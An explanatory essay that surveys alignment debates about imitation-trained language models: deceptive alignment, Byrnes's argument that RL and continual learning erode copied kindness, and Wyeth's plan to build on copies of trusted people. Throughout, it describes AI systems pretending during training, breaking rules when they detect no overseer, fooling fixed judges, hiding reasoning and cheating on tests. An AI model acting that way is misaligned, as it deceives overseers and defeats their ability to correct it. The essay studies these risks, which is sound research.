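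The last argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on "deceptive alignment". In this scenario, a model with its own goal realises that it is in training, behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change the goal, and pursues the goal once they release it. Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples are about RL. One of their two objections to applying these examples to imitation is that a model trained to predict doesn't need to think of itself as existing after the current prediction.

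The other is that training would wear away the hidden goal. As long as the model is pretending, the deceptive part of the network always decides to imitate. A fixed instruction to imitate would work equally well, so gradient descent can gradually reuse the deceptive part's weights to improve the predictions. Similarly, a network trained to recognise both pictures and music will get worse at music if it is then trained only on pictures.

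Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network. The objection about what a model has reason to believe is also incomplete, because web text now includes a great deal about how companies train and release language models. A model could learn from that text what it would never learn from its own experience. Their replies suggest that deceptive imitators are unlikely but don't rule them out.

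None of this applies to RL agents that plan over long periods. Cohen and Hutter consider those agents a serious extinction risk, because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents and to treat imitators more leniently.

### The actress who plays a kind character

Yudkowsky's comparison of a predictor to an actress raises another worry, since an actress can play a kind woman without being kind. In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia argue about this comparison. Doomimir says that predicting nice people doesn't make an AI nice, just as predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make it drunk. Simplicia replies that people only need the AI to behave well, just as it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk as long as she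 stays in character.

Simplicia's favourite example is clock arithmetic, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Researchers trained a small transformer on some sums of this type, then examined how it worked. It had learned to do the arithmetic by arranging the numbers in a circle and adding them much as one counts round a clock face, so it also got new sums right. Doomimir objects that a sum has a single right answer, while "goodness" does not. A network could match every example of good behaviour and still go badly wrong on cases that it treats as ordinary but we would not. Simplicia counters with two programs that learned to represent English words as numbers from different collections of text. The numbers looked nothing alike, but the pattern of similarities between words was almost the same, so even messy subjects can lead separate training runs to the same result.

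They also disagree about what to learn from an experiment with a video game. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right. Placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. Simplicia concludes that such failures have ordinary causes and remedies. Doomimir asks whether anyone would have predicted this failure, because a powerful AI might not leave people a chance to correct it. He adds that good behaviour in small matters proves little, since a con man will repay five dollars if he hopes to borrow more.

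Doomimir's deeper point is that an AI needs a detailed model of a nice person to predict one, but that model needn't control the AI's behavior. People, for example, can know what their bosses want without wanting it themselves. Simplicia replies that he is assuming the AI already contains an agent with aims of its own. She says a language model is only the model of people, with no separate agent using it.

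Simplicia has the stronger argument about pure imitators, since training on prediction alone gives a model no goal of its own to pursue outside its imitations. Doomimir has a better case about training on human approval, which he says rewards whatever makes raters press the thumbs-up button, including manipulation. Simplicia points out that networks can learn to read handwritten digits even when there are twenty random labels for every correct one. But random labels cancel out because they don't favor any particular wrong answer, whereas raters tend to share blind spots, so their errors often favor the same wrong answers.

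The same distinction limits a more hopeful view. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* describes how some alignment researchers came to think that pretraining may already teach a model the messy details of what people value. If so, nobody has to write those values down, but developers would still have to make the model act on them, which Doomimir doubts they can do.

### Why Byrnes expects the good behaviour to go

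Byrnes is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about imitation. He thinks it is why current language models mostly behave well, but he doesn't expect this to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he asks how an AI could do something very difficult, such as running an innovative company for years. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

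An AI may copy people, most of whom aren't ruthless, or it may be a consequentialist, which means it chooses actions for the results it expects. RL and planning algorithms produce consequentialists, and by default these use any method that works. If developers reward such a system for making the user happy, drugging the user is a good strategy. If they punish it for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught.

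Byrnes thinks the pure claim would be good news if it were true, but that a pure imitator can never get far enough beyond its training data to be a superintelligence. He doesn't find the foundation claim reassuring either, because he thinks developers could only take a language model that far by giving it the full power of consequentialism, and it would then lose the good behaviour it copied from people. Under the replacement claim, the AGI would have no copied good behaviour to lose. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that RL determines all of the competent behaviour of a brain-like AGI, so its reward function would be its only source of kindness. Evolution gave people social drives that make them care about each other. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that does the same, although Byrnes is working on it and thinks it can probably be done.

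Several commenters questioned whether copying people and being ruthless are the only options. Victor Levoso pointed out that optimists would expect a language model to become a consequentialist with human-like goals, since it starts out as an imitation of people. Humans routinely pursue results, and their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. He asked whether a model could learn by imitation to invent things the way humans do. He guesses that developers could probably get models to invent things with RL and perhaps better memory, but would accidentally make them ruthless unless the developers were very skilled or very lucky.

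Another commenter argued that deception doesn't benefit the deceiver. People are good at reading each other, so someone who only pretends to care about friends ends up with few of them, and developers can watch an AI far more closely than people watch each other. Byrnes answered that a clever, ruthless agent can act just as a sincere one would whenever that is useful, so training wouldn't favor sincerity. He also doubted that keeping up a pretence is hard, since people can chat about the plot of a television series and then about its actors without getting confused. In his view, lying tires most people because they feel bad about it.

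Some invented numbers show what this turns on. Suppose that secretly breaking a rule earns 1 point if nobody notices and costs 50 if somebody does, and that overseers catch one case in ten. An AI that can't tell when they are watching loses an average of

$$0.1 \times 50 - 0.9 \times 1 = 4.1 \text{ points}$$

each time it breaks the rule, so training will teach it not to. An AI that can tell will break the rule in the other nine cases and gain a point every time. Byrnes notes that language models already seem to recognise some of the tests that people give them. Closer inspection of an AI's thoughts might help, but he warns that if developers penalise whatever they find there, they also train the AI to hide it.

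### How continual learning might dilute pretraining

Byrnes thinks copied kindness would fade, mainly because of how language models would learn in the sealed datacentre. He thinks they would have to keep changing their weights, and to choose what to train on by some test of whether ideas work. That test would act as an objective, because the models would come to do more of whatever passes it. Eventually it would have shaped almost everything in the weights.

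Say that each year in the datacentre adds as much training as the whole of pretraining. After $t$ years, pretraining's share of the total is

$$\frac{1}{1+t},$$

which is a half after one year and about 1% after a hundred. Now suppose one team of models finds that it makes more discoveries when it hides its results from a rival team and so wins a larger share of the computers. If the test keeps whatever led to discoveries, it keeps the secrecy too. Byrnes expects countless changes of this kind to turn decent models into ruthless ones.

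Tests can make up much of a model's training without having much influence on its character, though. Testing whether a new alloy breaks doesn't teach a model to be cruel, and even a century of such tests might not change how it treats people. The argument holds only if ruthlessness usually helps a model pass. That would depend on what the test measures and how many opportunities to cheat it leaves.

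One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep such models nice, although he was less sure about superintelligence. He accepted that the weights would have to change but not that the objective would take over completely. Developers could continue "character training", which trains a model to behave according to a written description of its character, for as long as the model keeps learning. If that made up a tenth of each year's training, its share of the total would rise towards a tenth while pretraining's share shrank.

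Byrnes replied that character training works today because of what the model learned from people. In human writing, someone who promises to be honest is usually fairly honest afterwards. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, training a model on a promise of honesty would teach it to lie. The further the weights move from pretraining, the less reason there is to expect training on such promises to make the model honest. Developers could instead have a separate model with fixed weights judge the learner's behaviour. But strong training against a fixed judge teaches the learner to fool it, and Byrnes expects weak training not to be enough to correct a model that has drifted far.

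Suppose each round of new learning moves a model one unit away from its original character, and character training then removes 10% of the total distance. The distance after each correction levels off at 9 units. But if character training stops working on a model more than 5 units away, it fails in the seventh round, and nothing limits the drift after that. So the commenter's plan could work if developers keep the model close enough to its original character for the corrections to work, but nobody knows how close that is.

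The commenter also suggested that a model's existing values could guide what it learns. People interpret new experiences through what they already care about, and this often strengthens their values. They set goals that fit those values, get better at reaching them and tend to notice when success harms something more important. A model could similarly check whether it still fits its character before accepting a change. This would help most at the beginning, while the model's judgement is still sound, because its own checks can drift along with everything else.

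His last objection was that people learn a great deal from surprises, which involves neither copying anyone nor pursuing a result. Byrnes agreed, but said that this is how people learn what is true. It doesn't teach them what to do in a field nobody has explored, so it can't replace imitation or consequentialism as a guide to action. Byrnes's answer assumes that beliefs and goals can change independently, but the two are less clearly separate in language models.

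Byrnes and the commenter didn't settle the matter. Byrnes said they were arguing about a system that he thought was impossible and that the commenter hadn't described in detail. He didn't address the point that people notice when a goal conflicts with their values. Neither side can show which values would survive until someone specifies what the models train on and what determines whether an idea is worth keeping.

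### Building on copies of trusted people

Cole Wyeth developed a plan with Abram Demski to keep the safety of imitation while increasing the system's ability in small steps. It starts with a trusted person and a slightly more capable AI adviser. The person consults the adviser under strict rules meant to ensure that taking its advice does no harm on average. Engineers record what the two achieve together and train an imitator on the recordings. The imitator then takes the trusted person's place, with a slightly better adviser, and the process repeats. Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter for the claim that the imitation step is probably safe.

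The rules are the difficult part, because an adviser can mislead someone without lying. In a simplified version of one of Wyeth's examples, a person can either take \$6 or open one of ten locked boxes at random and keep what is inside, which is either \$10 or nothing. The adviser can pick the locks. If it opens seven boxes and they all contain money, the gamble is worth at least \$7 on average, so the person should choose the gamble. If it opens five full boxes and stops, it may be hiding that the other five are empty. The gamble might then be worth only \$5, so the person should take the \$6.

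Now suppose the person knows that the other five locks are too hard even for the adviser, and that any box is as likely to be full as empty. The adviser can't have chosen those boxes to deceive anyone, so the gamble is worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 7.5 \text{ dollars}.$$

A person who knows the limits of the adviser's ability can use more of its advice. In the strictest version of the plan, the adviser may only supply proofs of statements that the person chooses, and a computer checks the proofs, so the adviser can only decide whether to produce a valid proof.

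Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everyone carried out the plan correctly. He later doubted that the plan would work as it stands, because a language model does so much computation during pretraining that it is very hard to say which safeguards it can't get past. He still thinks the plan is useful as a simpler version of the alignment problem for theorists to study. One reader questioned the starting point, since dictators are people too. Wyeth replied that he would want many different trusted people to go through the process in parallel.

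Byrnes argued that an imitator that can't keep learning as a person does lacks the ability that matters most. The trusted person being copied might have solved a hard problem in a year, but the copy has only what that person knew when the recording was made. If engineers add another method of continual learning, he argued, the system is no longer purely an imitator. The argument that a good imitation of a person won't kill everyone then no longer applies, because the added method may change how the system behaves.

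Byrnes illustrated the second possibility with Pac-Man. An agent learns by imitating players who are always kind to the ghosts. Engineers then train it further with RL, using the score as the reward. It soon stops being kind, because kindness earns no points.

Wyeth answered that he wasn't proposing to add a different objective. He hoped better algorithms could imitate how a person learns, in which case the safety argument would still apply. He also thought the plan would have some value without the copying step, though it might not scale as far. He expected imitation to keep up with other methods. In his view, AIs will be less dangerous if they never learn to cope with situations far from their training data. If they do learn this, he saw no reason for imitators to lag far behind.

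Byrnes disagreed with the last point. If nobody had ever played Go, an imitator would have nothing to copy, but a system like AlphaZero could still teach itself the game. He concluded that other methods could produce a dangerous AGI while imitators stayed weak. Wyeth accepted that language models might start improving themselves before faithful imitation is possible. He thinks every alignment plan fails in that case.

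So resolving the dilemma depends on whether continual learning can itself be imitated. Even if it can, the safety argument weakens over time. Recordings can show how people change over ten years, but once the copy has been learning alone for fifty years, there is no person left to compare it with. Small errors in how it learns could also grow, as the lane-keeping car's steering errors do. Nobody could check whether the copy was still faithful, even if Cohen and Hutter are right that a faithful copy would still behave like a person.

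### What happens to copied behaviour under heavy RL

Byrnes and his critics make different predictions about models that have had a lot of RL, and findings from 2025 and 2026 offer some support to both. Users reported that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier chatbots, as Byrnes would expect if rewarding results erodes what a model copied from people. Yet Anthropic researchers hadn't noticed their persona selection model becoming less accurate as post-training grew. Copied character can also change quickly without RL, as it did in the emergent misalignment experiments, which trained models by imitation on insecure code.

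It is hard to draw conclusions from this, because RL so far seems to have mostly strengthened abilities that base models already had. If pretraining still supplies most of a model's abilities, both sides should expect much of its human character to survive. Bad behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because a model that cheats on tests may be copying people who do the same.

A commenter asked Byrnes directly whether he would change his mind if models stayed decent when RL dominated their training. Byrnes said it depends on what "dominated" means, since RL can use the most computing power without doing the most to shape the model. He gave three results that would trouble him to different degrees:

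- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model by RL from random weights and got one that wasn't ruthless.
- He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much RL that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.
- He might be confused if a decent model regularly gave answers that its base model would almost never produce, however cleverly anyone sampled from it.

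He added that being confused would not mean he had changed his mind, since he might find an explanation. The third result is the easiest to look for with existing methods, because researchers already compare trained models with their base models over hundreds of attempts. They would also have to measure the model's honesty and considerateness before and after RL, on tasks where dishonesty would help it succeed and it has no sign that anyone is checking.
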